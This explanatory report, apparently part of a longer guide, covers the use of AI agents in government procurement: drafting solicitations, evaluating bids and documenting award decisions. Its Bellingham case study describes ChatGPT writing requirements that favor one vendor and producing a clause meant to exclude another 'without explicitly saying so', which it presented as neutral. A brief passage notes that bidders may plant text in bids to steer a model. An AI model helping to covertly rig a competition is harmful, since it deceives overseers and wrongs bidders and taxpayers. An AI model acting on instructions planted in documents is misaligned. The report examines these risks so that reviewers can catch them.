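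Before publication, someone who did not draft the solicitation should review it alongside the list of needs and the agent's prompts. The reviewer needs enough time and the authority to remove a requirement. The contracting officer then issues the solicitation. Companies generally have to protest its terms before bids are due, so a bidder that doesn't suspect a slanted requirement until it sees the scores will usually be too late to protest.

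### Bellingham's billing software

In 2025, Bellingham, a city of 97,000 people in Washington State, replaced the software that handles more than 400,000 utility bill payments a year. Reporters later obtained the project manager's ChatGPT logs through a public-records request. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to 'exclude' vendor from city contract* gives the fullest account. The project manager used ChatGPT as a chatbot, one request at a time, so the logs show how each piece of text was produced.

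The employee started with market research, asking other cities about their software and arranging demonstrations by five vendors. Staff from finance, IT and public works attended. VertexOne and Origin SmartCity emerged as the favorites. After second demonstrations in late February, the employee told a colleague that VertexOne was "by far everyone's strong preference" on technology.

The employee then tried to avoid a competition. In a draft email to the city's purchasing manager, the employee wrote that a request for proposals would only mean "jumping through hoops", and ChatGPT reworded it more politely. The employee also asked whether Bellingham could use a contract that the city of Kent, also in Washington, was preparing with VertexOne. The purchasing manager refused and said Bellingham would have to follow its standard process.

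On March 13 the employee gave ChatGPT an old city request for proposals and asked for one in a similar style for billing software. The employee then turned to the requirements matrix, a checklist for vendors to complete, and asked for requirements that would "favor VertexOne over Origin Smart City". ChatGPT suggested five, and two appeared word for word in the published matrix. One was for a fully managed, "cloud-native" service, and the other was for a long-term support plan and at least ten years of financial viability. In its explanation, ChatGPT guessed that Origin "may focus more on" smart-city applications than on billing, although city staff had already seen Origin's product twice.

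ChatGPT had also noted that Origin used another company's software for part of its platform. The employee asked for a requirement that the vendor's product not be built on top of another platform, and then wrote, "tailor this requirement to exclude origin smart city without explicitly saying so". ChatGPT never questioned the request and produced text barring software that relies on a third-party platform to dictate its architecture, data control or main functions. It added that this would keep "the language neutral". The text barring such software also went into the matrix verbatim.

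The published matrix had 350 requirements, at least 16 of which matched ChatGPT's text word for word. KNKX connects three of those 16 to prompts about favoring or excluding a vendor. The other matches may have been harmless. The records do not show whether ChatGPT also influenced requirements that the employee reworded.

Colleagues had little chance to object because the employee wanted the documents to reach the purchasing department the next day. The employee sent the selection committee an email, drafted by ChatGPT, that asked for "essential feedback rather than minor revisions". The competition stayed open for 13 days, the minimum under state law, and 13 companies bid. The employee also sat on the committee that scored the bids.

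Each committee member scored the bids out of 100 across seven categories, and each gave VertexOne full marks in every category except cost. VertexOne finished with 275 points and Origin with 190. VertexOne bid about $2.5 million for five years and Origin $1.45 million. Several other vendors bid less than $1 million. On June 17, Mayor Kim Lund approved a contract with VertexOne, which KNKX reported was worth $2.7 million.

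When the reporters contacted the city in December 2025, it began fact-finding with an independent investigator. Lund called the allegations "very serious" but said the city's initial assessment suggested there was more context than first appeared. She said Bellingham builds many perspectives and safeguards into its purchasing, and that using AI to get around purchasing policies would be unacceptable whatever the investigation found. The city expected to finish in early 2026 but does not appear to have published the outcome. A later Cascade PBS interview with the reporter, *Stories on city employees’ AI use in WA leads to impact nationwide*, mentions the investigation but gives no result.

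### Whether the wording changed the result

The logs are unusually direct evidence that the employee asked for requirements that would favor one company and exclude another, and that the city published some of the results unchanged. Andrew Hamilton, a lawyer who specializes in procurement fraud, told KNKX that such intent is usually hard to prove and that cases tend to come to light through whistleblowers. He called the exchanges a "major red flag" but would not draw a legal conclusion without all the facts.

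The logs do not show that the employee stood to gain, and the reporter, Nate Sanford, says in NWPB's *Unpacked* that he found no sign of a financial motive. The emails suggest that the employee thought the choice was already obvious. The published excerpts do not show that anyone else on the committee knew about the prompts.

It is much less certain that the wording won VertexOne the contract. Staff reportedly preferred VertexOne before anyone had drafted a requirement, so that preference could explain both the prompts and the scores. The clause meant to exclude Origin also failed, since the committee scored Origin's bid and ranked it second. The employee's vote probably did not decide the outcome either. VertexOne led by 85 points, so removing the employee's scorecard would have put Origin ahead only if the employee had scored VertexOne more than 85 points above Origin.

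The requirements could still have affected the other members' scores, because the whole committee used a scoring sheet that ChatGPT had helped write. They could also have lowered the cheaper vendors' scores or discouraged other companies from bidding. To find out, an investigator would need the individual scorecards, each bidder's answers to the matrix and the method for converting those answers into points. The committee, or preferably a new one, could then rescore the bids without the suspect requirements, though this would not account for companies that never bid.

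Paying more was not in itself improper. Washington law lets a city buy software through negotiation and choose the "most advantageous" proposal, with price as one factor, according to MRSC's *Purchasing Materials, Equipment, and Supplies*, a guide for the state's local governments. The solicitation must identify the significant evaluation factors and their relative importance, and must go to enough qualified suppliers to permit reasonable competition. MRSC adds that a local government may even specify a brand if officials document why no other will do. Bellingham might therefore have been able to state its preference lawfully, and competing vendors could then have disputed its reasons, which they could not do while the preference was hidden in a technical requirement.

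### Checking the requirements one at a time

GAO does not review city contracts like this one, but anyone can use its test as a checklist. A reviewer in Bellingham could have applied it before publication without seeing the prompts. The reviewer would have started with the city's notice, which is reproduced on BidNet Direct, a site that lists public tenders. In it, the city requested a cloud-based billing system that had a self-service portal for customers and connected to the city's finance, mapping, meter-reading and inspection software. The table applies the test to the three requirements that the reporters connected to the prompts.

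| Requirement | Need it might serve | What the reviewer could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Fully managed, cloud-native service with disaster recovery | The notice asked for a cloud-based system | Keep the hosting and recovery terms, but ask what "cloud-native" adds and state the longest acceptable outage |
| Long-term support plan and at least ten years of financial viability | Bills must go out throughout the contract | Ask why a five-year contract needs ten years, and whether bidders should prove past results or future prospects |
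| No reliance on a third-party platform that dictates architecture, data control or main functions | None in the notice, though the city might want control of its data and fewer points of failure | Ask for evidence of the risk, and consider requiring data export and one company to answer for all faults |

The first requirement would probably be acceptable with clearer wording. The second serves a real need but is so vague that two bidders could read it differently. The review should have stopped at the third, because it matches nothing in the notice and a looser term might protect the city just as well. The third is also hard to reconcile with the first, because cloud software commonly runs on another company's infrastructure.

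Even so, the third requirement resembles the ban on separately licensed recovery software that GAO accepted from the IRS. It might have passed the same test if Bellingham's IT staff had described a specific failure they feared from layered software and explained why a contract term could not prevent it. The reviewer should have asked the IT staff about this, not ChatGPT, which had already shown that it would justify the clause.

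Some of ChatGPT's text went into the request for proposals itself, and someone who has already chosen a product can write a statement of need to fit it. The reviewer should therefore also compare the notice with documents from before the demonstrations, such as complaints about the old billing system.

Checking 350 requirements at three minutes each would take about seventeen and a half hours, too long for the employee's next-day deadline. An agent could shorten the work by comparing every requirement with the market research and flagging those that only one of the leading vendors appears to meet. An official would then study the flagged requirements, ask the vendors to confirm the facts, and check a sample of the rest in case the agent had missed some.

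The reviewer should be someone who did not attend the demonstrations and will not score the bids. Officials who know the work often help both write requirements and evaluate bids, and a small city may have few alternatives. But in Bellingham, the employee who had tried to exclude Origin then scored its bid, when a colleague from another department could have done so instead.

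## Evaluating bids with an agent and checking its findings

When the three help-desk bids arrive, the evaluation board must turn several hundred pages into findings the source selection authority can rely on. Some agencies now reserve the right to use AI for part of this work. In one solicitation, U.S. Special Operations Command told bidders that a tool might summarize their proposals, check compliance and highlight "areas of potential strength, weakness, or risk", while government staff would make every final judgment. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, which quotes the solicitation, calls this unwise because strengths, weaknesses and risks are nearly the whole basis for the award in a best-value tradeoff.

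An agent evaluates bids in about seven steps. It loads the bids, extracts their claims, compares the claims with the solicitation's criteria, drafts findings, proposes ratings, compares the bids and passes the result to the board. Each step has a typical error. Most of these errors leave visible signs, but an evaluator will usually notice them only when reading the draft alongside the bid.

### From the bids to the draft findings

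Software converts a bid into text that the model can process. Tables, charts and scanned pages may come out garbled or disappear. For *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) had to rebuild the timelines in research proposals as text tables because the originals were often images. If Company A shows its night shifts in a color-coded chart, the agent may report that the bid offers no night cover. A gap in the converted text, such as a page with no words, is a sign of this problem. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in Portugal that checks claims for home energy improvements. About 10% of the documents arrive in formats the system cannot process, and it sensibly leaves them out and notifies the reviewer to check them by hand.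 A bidder may also plant text in a bid to influence the model, so the agency should screen the files and treat everything in them as material to evaluate, never as instructions.

Next, the agent lists what each company promises, such as the number of technicians, their hours and how fast they will answer. It may leave a promise out, or change "we expect to offer" to "we will provide". If a cell in the resulting table is blank where the other two companies have an entry, an evaluator should search the bid before accepting the blank. *Read and Ignore* (2026), which tested ten models as agents in simulated public services, found that the main risks were omitted work and documents that contradicted the records. Agents that were free to choose what to do read the files but did little, while agents instructed to produce something often did so without reading. The board should therefore check the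 log to see whether the agent opened every file.

The agent then compares the claims with the criteria. It may apply a criterion that isn't in the solicitation, because the model has learned what solicitations usually include. For example, it might mark Company B down for lacking a quality certificate that the solicitation didn't require. A reviewer can detect this error by checking whether each weakness the agent reports matches a line of the solicitation.

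The trial in which three agents reviewed a mock $8.5 million proposal appears to contain an error of this sort. According to ATARC (2026), the nonprofit that ran it, the system's most significant finding was that the proposal lacked a Certificate of Current Cost or Pricing Data, which the system flagged as an "immediate rejection risk". ATARC presents the finding as correct and cites the agreement between two analyses as a sign of reliability. But under the codified Federal Acquisition Regulation, a company signs that certificate after the parties agree on a price, and agencies generally may not demand certified cost data when competition sets the price, so its absence from a proposal is normally not a defect. The two analyses also came from the same system and could easily share a misreading. ATARC acknowledges that such a system may flag compliant text as deficient, and it advises keeping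 the passage behind each flag so that an expert can check it.

An agent may fabricate findings when it writes up its results. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for German public bodies, distinguishes output that contradicts real-world facts from output that the supplied documents do not support. It describes the second kind as often more pressing for public bodies, because their staff mostly work from specific documents. Unsupported output is also harder to notice than an obvious factual error, such as placing Seattle in Oregon. The Army has conceded that one weakness it recorded against the contractor TRAX had no support in the record, and TRAX's lawsuit calls it a "classic AI hallucination", according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026).

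The agency should require each finding to include the exact words from the bid as well as a page reference, because a model can invent a page number as easily as a weakness. A text search can then show whether those words are in the bid, and a person can judge whether they support the finding. Software can help with that judgment too. *HalluPeer* (2026) tests programs that look for fabrications in scientific peer reviews. Some of them retrieve the most relevant passages of the paper and judge whether they support the reviewer's statement. A similar program could help evaluators decide which findings to check first, but they would still need to check the rest, because the program's verdict is also the output of a model.

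Losing bidders also look for signs that AI wrote the evaluation. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) advises contractors to watch for misdescribed proposals, stock phrases such as "lacks sufficient detail" repeated across findings, and abrupt changes of style. Human evaluators have reused stock phrases for decades, so repetition is weak evidence that a machine wrote a finding, but it is a good reason to check whether the finding refers to anything specific in the bid.

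### Rating the bids and comparing them

An agent that reads one bid at a time can treat similar bids inconsistently. Companies B and C both promise overnight staffing, but the agent may record "dedicated night team" as a strength for C but not for B. Each company's findings look reasonable on their own. An evaluator can spot the error only by comparing the three companies' findings on each criterion and asking why a strength recorded for one is missing for another.

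Models also tend to give every bid nearly the same rating. Tores (2024), in *Evaluating SBIR Proposals*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 score 133 small-business proposals for defense research funding. GPT-4's scores clustered around a single peak, while the human scores spread widely. Tores rewrote the instructions to say that only one or two proposals would win and that the scores needed a realistic spread, but the distribution barely changed. When scores are this close, small random changes between runs can reverse the ranking. The board can detect this by running the agent several times and checking whether the ranking stays the same.

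The order and length of the bids can also affect the agent's judgment. According to research cited in *CAPRA* (2026), a paper on assessing software designs, models that judge open-ended text tend to favor longer answers and are sensitive to the order of the information. The board can test for order effects by having the agent compare B with C and then C with B. If the preference changes with the order, the agent has no basis for preferring either.

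Models can also favor text that a model wrote. This bias would hurt a small company that writes its own bid in plain language, and it would reward companies for polishing their text, which has nothing to do with running a help desk. An evaluator can test for it by having a person and a model each reword the same section of a bid without changing the substance, then checking whether the rating changes.

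Doubts can be lost in the last step, when the result is passed to the board. An evaluator may have rejected the weakness in Company A's staffing plan, but the agent's summary may still include it because the agent drew on its first draft. A sentence in the recommendation that no accepted finding supports is a sign of this problem. George Mason University advises agencies to record which outputs the evaluators accepted and which they rejected. With that record, a board member can trace every sentence of the recommendation in about an hour.

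### Experiments on models as evaluators

Most of the relevant experiments concern research grants. Like bids, grant applications are long, compete for limited money and are judged against published criteria. But a grant reviewer has to guess whether an idea will work, while an evaluator can compare much of what a help-desk bid promises with stated requirements. Results from grants therefore apply more to findings of strength and weakness than to findings of compliance.

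The largest of these studies is British. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,267 applications from 2023. The applications had been made to two research councils, one for the social sciences and one for engineering and the physical sciences. Each model scored each application up to ten times, with slightly different wording each time, and the researchers averaged the scores. They then compared rankings using a measure that equals 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

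The agreement of the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, with an individual reviewer averaged 0.19, while the reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.24. If the reviewers' average is the right answer, the model would pick the better of two applications 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The gap was wider for the panel members who meet to rank the applications, whose agreement was 0.38 with one another and 0.14 with the model. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because it had only two sections of each application, and the panel members had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which would tend to bring their scores closer together.

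Other studies of ranking have found anything from weak to strong agreement between models and human reviewers. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, tested models on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The highest correlation was 0.33, a little over half the agreement between the human reviewers. The model did better with only the title and summary than with the full text, which suggests that it was responding to general features of a topic rather than weighing the details of the plan. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (Ding, Thomson and colleagues, 2025), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where scientists compete for time on shared equipment, presents models as a consistent and cheap alternative to human review. Thelwall and colleagues put the correlations in that study between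 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the year and the tool.

Thorne and colleagues tested whether a model detects what is wrong with a proposal, which a ranking does not reveal. They took six real proposals to the engineering council and damaged them in 42 ways, for example by inflating the budget, removing key staff or deleting the explanations of abbreviations. A small OpenAI model then reviewed the damaged versions in more than 7,000 trials and caught 21% of the flaws. It caught 41% of mismatches between a proposal and the funding call, but only 6% of the flaws in clarity, and it never flagged an unexplained abbreviation. The researchers think that models fill such gaps from context when they should flag them. An agent might similarly read a vague sentence about "extended support hours" in Company B's bid as a promise of night cover.

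The same experiment compared three ways of organizing the review. The model caught 29% of the flaws when it reviewed a proposal section by section, and 17% when it read everything at once. The third method, a "council", used five simulated reviewers with different outlooks, including a cost analyst and a methodology skeptic. They ranked one another's comments before a simulated chair combined them. The council also caught 17%, at much greater expense.

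The researchers also measured how much of the variation in scores came from real differences between versions of the proposals and how much from noise between repeated runs. Real differences accounted for half of the variation in the section-by-section reviews, 14% in the single readings and 11% in the council's. Reviewing by section therefore looks like the best of the three methods, though half of its variation was still noise. It also produced scores about 1.2 points lower on a six-point scale, so an agency that switched methods partway through a purchase would treat bidders unequally.

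The errors are most serious when a model decides what people get to read. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) examined 959 proposals to a national program in India, of which a committee had sent 323 on to expert review. A language model kept 148 of those 323, while a much simpler method that looked for keywords chosen by specialists kept 255. The model may have done worse partly because the researchers added rules that excluded any proposal containing certain phrases. Even so, the paper's main point applies to bids. Letting a weak one through adds some reading time, which is less serious than removing a good one that nobody will then read.

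Tores had found something similar with GPT-4. Depending on the prompt, the model correctly classified 68% to 72% of the proposals as competitive or noncompetitive, but labeling them all competitive would have been right 74% to 75% of the time. Under each prompt, the model would have discarded 19 or 20 proposals that human scores had rated competitive.

Models do better at checking facts against documents. The Portuguese system for home improvements handled about 80,000 applications, with about eleven documents each, and compared applicants' claims with their invoices and certificates. In a test of 200 samples, 88% of its outputs were accurate and most of the errors were minor. Reviewers worked about 20% faster. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. Marques and colleagues take this as a sign of fewer mistakes, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out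 other causes.

The same team's second system helped evaluate companies' applications for money to expand abroad by labeling each planned activity as marketing or organizational, with more mixed results. On 764 past applications, its labels matched the reviewers' about 70% of the time and the applicants' more often. This tendency to accept applicants' descriptions of themselves is a weakness in a system meant to evaluate bids.

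Nearly all these studies used either small models that a public body can run on its own computers or models from 2024 or earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current agent would perform. An agency can still copy the methods. It can damage finished bids in known ways, as Thorne and colleagues did, and count how many of the defects its own agent catches. The results may change which model it prefers. *Read and Ignore* reports that a European university used a test like this to choose an assistant for advising applicants. The university picked one of the least productive models because that model had written no files that contradicted the records or consisted of boilerplate.

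### How many false findings to expect

Even a low error rate adds up over a whole evaluation. Suppose the agent drafts 40 findings on each of the three help-desk bids, and each finding has a 2% chance of being fabricated, a rate assumed here rather than measured. The board should then expect 120 × 0.02 = 2.4 fabricated findings. The chance that all 120 are sound is 0.98^120, or about 9%, so the chance of at least one fabrication is about 91%. If the rate were 0.2%, about 21% of such evaluations would still contain at least one.

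The 91% holds only if the findings are independent, so that one fabrication makes another neither more nor less likely. Errors often come in clusters. If the agent misreads a staffing table, it may write four false findings from it. If all fabrications came in fours, with the same 2% rate overall, the expected number would still be 2.4, but the chance of at least one would fall to about 45%, since there would be only 30 independent opportunities for error. The evaluations that did go wrong would each have four or more false findings, possibly all about the same company.

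A busy board might decide to check a random quarter of the draft's 120 findings. If two of the 120 are false, a check of 30 will miss both about 56% of the time. The first false finding has a 90 in 120 chance of staying outside the sample and the second has an 89 in 119 chance, and multiplying the two gives 0.56. This figure depends only on drawing the sample at random, not on the independence assumption. The board would have to check 93 findings to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the two, and 117 to have the same chance of catching both.

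Sampling can therefore help estimate how reliable an agent is, but it cannot show that a particular evaluation is correct. The board has to fully check every finding that could eliminate a company, change a rating or justify paying more. Most of the 120 findings will meet this test, because a finding that could do none of these things has little place in the evaluation. Checking all 120 at five minutes each would take ten hours, which is modest for a contract worth more than $10 million.

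Those ten hours would not reveal an omission such as Company A's missed page. To catch one, an evaluator has to start from each criterion and search each bid for anything relevant to it.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Rules on government AI usually try to catch errors by requiring a person to review the output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they overestimate people's ability to oversee algorithms. The research Green reviewed suggests that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that neither explanations nor instructions to use discretion reliably help. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of human review makes a faulty tool look acceptable and shifts the blame to the staff who operate it. Green proposes that an agency first justify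 using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of review works, and then submit both to public scrutiny.

Experiments offer some reassurance about whether officials trust algorithms too much. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. Participants made a decision after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. In all three studies, those who saw the algorithm's prediction were no more likely to follow it than those who saw the expert's. In the second study, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent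 scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits had made them wary.

These results count against the idea that officials defer to a machine simply because it is a machine. They are less reassuring about bid evaluation. The studies compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert and did not test how many errors people catch, so they would not detect a problem if an official followed both too readily. Participants also saw a short prediction alongside the contrary evidence, whereas an evaluator reads an agent's long, fluent draft and may have to find the contrary evidence in a bid of hundreds of pages. Roe and Turnipseed expect deference to grow when time is short, which the Dutch studies did not set out to measure.

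Evidence from language models in real use suggests more deference to the model. In the Portuguese program for companies, Marques and colleagues compared reviewers' summaries of applications with the model's, using a similarity measure on which 1 means practically identical. The average was 0.77 for 50 past applications that people had reviewed without the tool, and 0.99 for 11 applications in the current round, where reviewers had the model's summary in front of them. Measures of shared wording rose from below 0.35 to above 0.9.

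The researchers interpreted this as better alignment and more uniform reviewing. A simpler explanation is that reviewers kept the model's text nearly word for word. Some may have checked it carefully first, and the sample was only 11 applications. But when the texts are this similar, readers can no longer tell from the summaries whether a person formed a view of the application, so the summaries would not help a source selection authority who must exercise independent judgment.

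The home-improvement system steers reviewers' attention more openly. When an invoice matches the claim, the system marks the item "No Verification Needed". In the test, this let reviewers skip about 76% of the checks, which accounts for the time savings. The researchers found that false matches were rare, but with 80,000 applications and about 80 items on each checklist, reviewers would skip nearly five million checks. If even one match in a thousand were false, they would miss almost 5,000 errors. Reviewers can therefore trust the system too much when it clears an item. They can also trust its flags too little, since some lost confidence in the tool after minor errors or false alarms.

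### Ways to organize the review

An agency has to arrange the work so that errors are found, because telling people to be careful does little. The main ways of arranging it catch different errors.

| Design | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators rate the bids before seeing the agent's draft | Omissions, and differences between the agent's view and the board's | Errors that people and the agent share |
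| Evaluators check every cited page | Fabricated findings and distorted quotations | Passages the agent never cited |
| Evaluators check only what the agent flags as doubtful | Errors the agent has some sign of | Fabrications that the agent presents with confidence |
| Reviewers work on a practice draft with planted errors | Weaknesses in the review itself | Errors in the live evaluation |

Rating first gives the strongest protection, because the evaluator forms an opinion before seeing the draft. The agent can still help afterwards. Sandström and Thelwall describe how ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, offered reviewers a model's suggestions after they had finished their first reviews. Of those who accepted the offer, 27% made changes. This figure does not show whether the decisions improved, but the reviewers had already formed a view and could weigh the suggestions against it.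 Similarly, an evaluator who missed Company A's night cover when rating its bid could learn of it from the agent.

The drawback is that evaluators must read every bid, so the agency saves much less time. As a compromise, two of three evaluators could rate the bids before seeing the agent's draft while the third starts from it, and the agency could then compare their findings. La Caixa, a Spanish foundation that funds medical research, uses a related arrangement for rejections. A model picks out the weakest applications, two experts read each of these quickly, and the foundation rejects an application without full review only if both experts agree that it is weak. Sandström and Thelwall report that this has slightly reduced the number of reviews, which is roughly what one would expect when people still read every application the model picks out.

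Checking every cited page takes less work than rating first and deals directly with fabrications. It works best when the evaluator reads the page before the finding, because someone who has just read that the staffing plan is thin will tend to see a thin plan. Flags and confidence scores help evaluators decide what to check first, but evaluators should not use them to decide what to leave unchecked, because the system can fabricate a finding without flagging it or giving it a low confidence score.

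A second model can search for quotations and spot contradictions, but it may not be able to replace a human checker because it may misread a chart in the same way as the first. The council of simulated reviewers did no better than a single reading, which suggests that more opinions from one model add little.

An agency can test whether the review works, as Green demands, by planting errors in the agent's draft. It takes the draft from a finished purchase, adds ten false findings, gives it to evaluators who do not know which findings were planted, and counts how many they notice. It should not do this in a live purchase, where a planted finding that evaluators miss might affect the award.

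Suppose the evaluators notice seven of the ten. If they did equally well on the 120 help-desk findings, with the same 2% rate and the same assumption of independence, there would still be about a 51% chance that they missed at least one fabrication. The agency would learn from the test that its review was too weak, which it would not have learned by merely requiring human review. It could then try another design, such as giving evaluators more time or having two of them check each page.

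### The inconsistency of human panels

Supporters reply that critics compare agents with an ideal board that does not exist, and the evidence for this is good. The British reviewers' agreement of 0.24 is low, and an earlier study of some 4,000 social science proposals, which Thelwall and colleagues cite, found agreement of 0.2. Sandström and Thelwall find that studies of major funders in the United States and Europe often report values between 0.2 and 0.4. Part of the disagreement is legitimate, since one reviewer may care more about originality and another about whether the plan is feasible. But the disagreement also means an applicant's success depends partly on who reads the application.

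Human panels can also be consistently biased against one group. In 1997, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold used the 1994 Swedish applications to show that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. A model that did only slightly worse than an average reviewer might improve on some panels if an agency could test it for such a bias before using it. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that a model could replace one of several initial reviewers or help to spot bias, though they consider it too weak for the final panel stage.

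This reply is strong against anyone who would reject an agent merely because its ratings differ from a board's, but it is a much weaker defense of fabricated findings. Two evaluators who disagree about Company A's staffing plan have normally both read it, and each can point to what worries them. An agent that reports a weakness with no basis in the bid has made a factual error, and human disagreement about judgments does not make that error more acceptable.

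Human evaluators also make different errors from one another, so discussion can expose those errors, and averaging several scores cancels some of them out. Averaging ten runs of one model reduces the random noise in its scores, but any bias toward long or polished bids will remain in all ten runs and in every other purchase for which agencies use that model.

To find out whether the agent improves its own bid evaluations, an agency would need to have two boards evaluate the same finished bids, one with the agent and one without. A third group would check every finding against the bids. If the board with the agent made fewer factual errors and missed fewer of the bidders' promises, the inconsistency of human panels would be a good argument for using the agent.

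## Giving reasons for a decision an agent helped to make

Once the board has checked the agent's findings, the source selection authority has to choose a company and explain the choice in writing. An agent can draft that explanation in a minute, under all the headings a lawyer would look for. But to survive a challenge, it must meet tests that American courts and regulators set before language models existed.

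### The American tests

The most general test requires an agency to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The Supreme Court applied it in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road safety agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because it doubted that drivers would use the belts carmakers planned to install. The Court held that the agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags.

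The Court listed several ways to fail this test, and two of them match common errors by agents. The agency's explanation may run counter to the evidence, as it would if the official relied on a weakness the agent made up. The agency may also ignore an important aspect of the problem, as it would if nobody noticed Company A's page on night cover. But the Court will uphold an unclear decision if it can reasonably discern how the agency reached it.

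In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court would uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency had relied on when it acted. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let managers of a utility company benefit from shares they bought during its reorganization, citing court precedents that, according to the Court, did not support the refusal. The commission's lawyers offered other grounds, but the Court would not uphold the order on those. The commission then decided the case again, reached the same result for reasons based on its own experience, and won in 1947.

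Under *Chenery*, an agency may therefore decide again, but its lawyers cannot defend the original decision in court with new reasons. If the official signs an agent's paragraph about Company B that gives no real reason, and the lawyers later find an excellent one in B's bid, they cannot substitute it. GAO is somewhat more flexible. It considers later explanations that fill in the details of a judgment already in the record, but gives little weight to new judgments that officials make during a protest.

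For negotiated purchases, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *15.308 Source selection decision* requires the official to compare the bids against all the criteria in the solicitation and exercise independent judgment. The official must also document the reasons for any tradeoffs, "including benefits associated with additional costs", but doesn't have to quantify the tradeoffs.

The overhaul of the regulation moves this section to 15.205 under the same title, as the two tables of contents in Edwards show. The duty of independent judgment carries over. Koses mentions no change to the section but does not claim to list every change, so officials should check the exact wording their own agency has adopted. That wording may change again, since the public comment period on the permanent version closed only on October 19, 2026, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed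 Rules*. Even if it does, the *State Farm* standard would still apply to contract awards, because Congress made it binding by statute and the officials rewriting the regulation cannot repeal it.

### How much of others' analysis an official may adopt

Tillipman cites three Court of Federal Claims decisions on how far an official may rely on an evaluation board. In *Information Sciences* (2007), the court let officials adopt the board's analysis if their decision also gave a rationale that showed independent judgment. In *Serco* (2008), it held that an agency must do more than "parrot back" the bids' strengths and weaknesses. In *ATSC Aviation*, it held that officials need not repeat the board's analysis or document every detail behind their choice.

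Bidders cannot easily prove that an official failed to think independently. In *Peraton* (2022), GAO denied a protest that argued the selecting official had not exercised her own judgment. The Public Contracting Institute, a training organization, recommends the decision as a tutorial.

Under these decisions, the official can take the facts about each bid from the board but has to make the comparison personally. For the help desk, the official may rely on the board's finding that Company B will staff the desk overnight, but still has to explain why overnight staffing is worth paying $1.5 million more than Company A's price. An agent puts this division of work at risk because it drafts the findings and the comparison together, in the same confident style, and an official can adopt both with one signature.

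### Two awards with inadequate reasons

Two decisions from January 2026 show what reviewers find inadequate. Neither turns on AI, but an agent could easily produce the same defects.

In *Eleit Technology v. United States*, the Court of Federal Claims blocked an order by the Army's Aviation and Missile Command. This was probably the order for managing technical publications that Setty (2026) describes in *Judge Sustains Protest Over $10.9M Army Logistics Contract*. Both Eleit and the winner, LogiCore, had received an "Acceptable" technical rating. According to Perry (2026), in *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation*, the evaluators' worksheets mostly repeated the definition of that rating. The evaluators wrote that the bids "meet requirements", but they listed no strengths or weaknesses and cited nothing in either bid to support the rating.

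The Army had promised to choose the bid with the "greatest overall benefit" and to give technical features more weight than price. All five worksheets recorded only that each bid addressed the work adequately "at a minimum", so the selecting official had no technical differences to weigh against price. The solicitation also required any cited experience to be less than five years old. LogiCore cited much older experience, and the record did not show whether the evaluators had counted it. The court could not tell whether the Army had chosen the wrong company, because the Army had not written down enough for anyone to review.

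GAO's *Amentum Technology Inc.; SOS International LLC* (2026) concerns a far larger order, for intelligence analysts at U.S. Central Command. Nine companies gave oral presentations, which the Defense Intelligence Agency recorded. The agency had said it would choose the highest-rated bid with a fair and reasonable price. It chose General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT) at about $815 million. SOS International (SOSi) had the same "high confidence" rating and a price about $8 million lower, but the evaluators had noted one point against it and none against GDIT.

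The evaluators had concluded that SOSi, in answering a question about video systems, cited CENTRIXS, a network the military had shut down more than eight years earlier. GAO listened to the recording of the answer and heard no mention of CENTRIXS. The agency cited no passage of the recording and only repeated the evaluators' conclusion. GAO held that the record did not support the finding, and that SOSi might have won without that finding.

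SOSi had mentioned CENTRIXS once, while answering a different question. GDIT's lawyers argued that this remark justified the finding. GAO replied that the agency had never relied on the remark, and doubted that it would have supported the criticism. Likewise, if an AI agent cites the wrong page of a bid and the agency defends that citation, the agency may lose even though a better passage exists elsewhere.

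The incumbent, Amentum, won its protest on a different ground. The evaluators had praised GDIT for planning to improve existing staff's skills ("upskilling") and marked Amentum down for not mentioning it. The recording showed that Amentum had used the word and described a comparable training program. The agency answered that the two proposals were not identical. Owen (2026), in *January 2026 Bid Protest Sustain of the Month*, reads the decision as rejecting the idea that only near-identical wording can prove unequal treatment. Owen's firm represented Amentum, but the reading fits the decision, since GAO asked whether the differences in the proposals explained the differences in the findings.

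GAO rejected two of Amentum's other arguments. Evaluators may credit the same feature more than once if it bears on separate parts of the evaluation, such as training and the handover from the old contractor. They may also consider matters the solicitation does not name if its stated criteria logically include them. An agent's draft is therefore not defective merely because it uses a word that is not in the solicitation.

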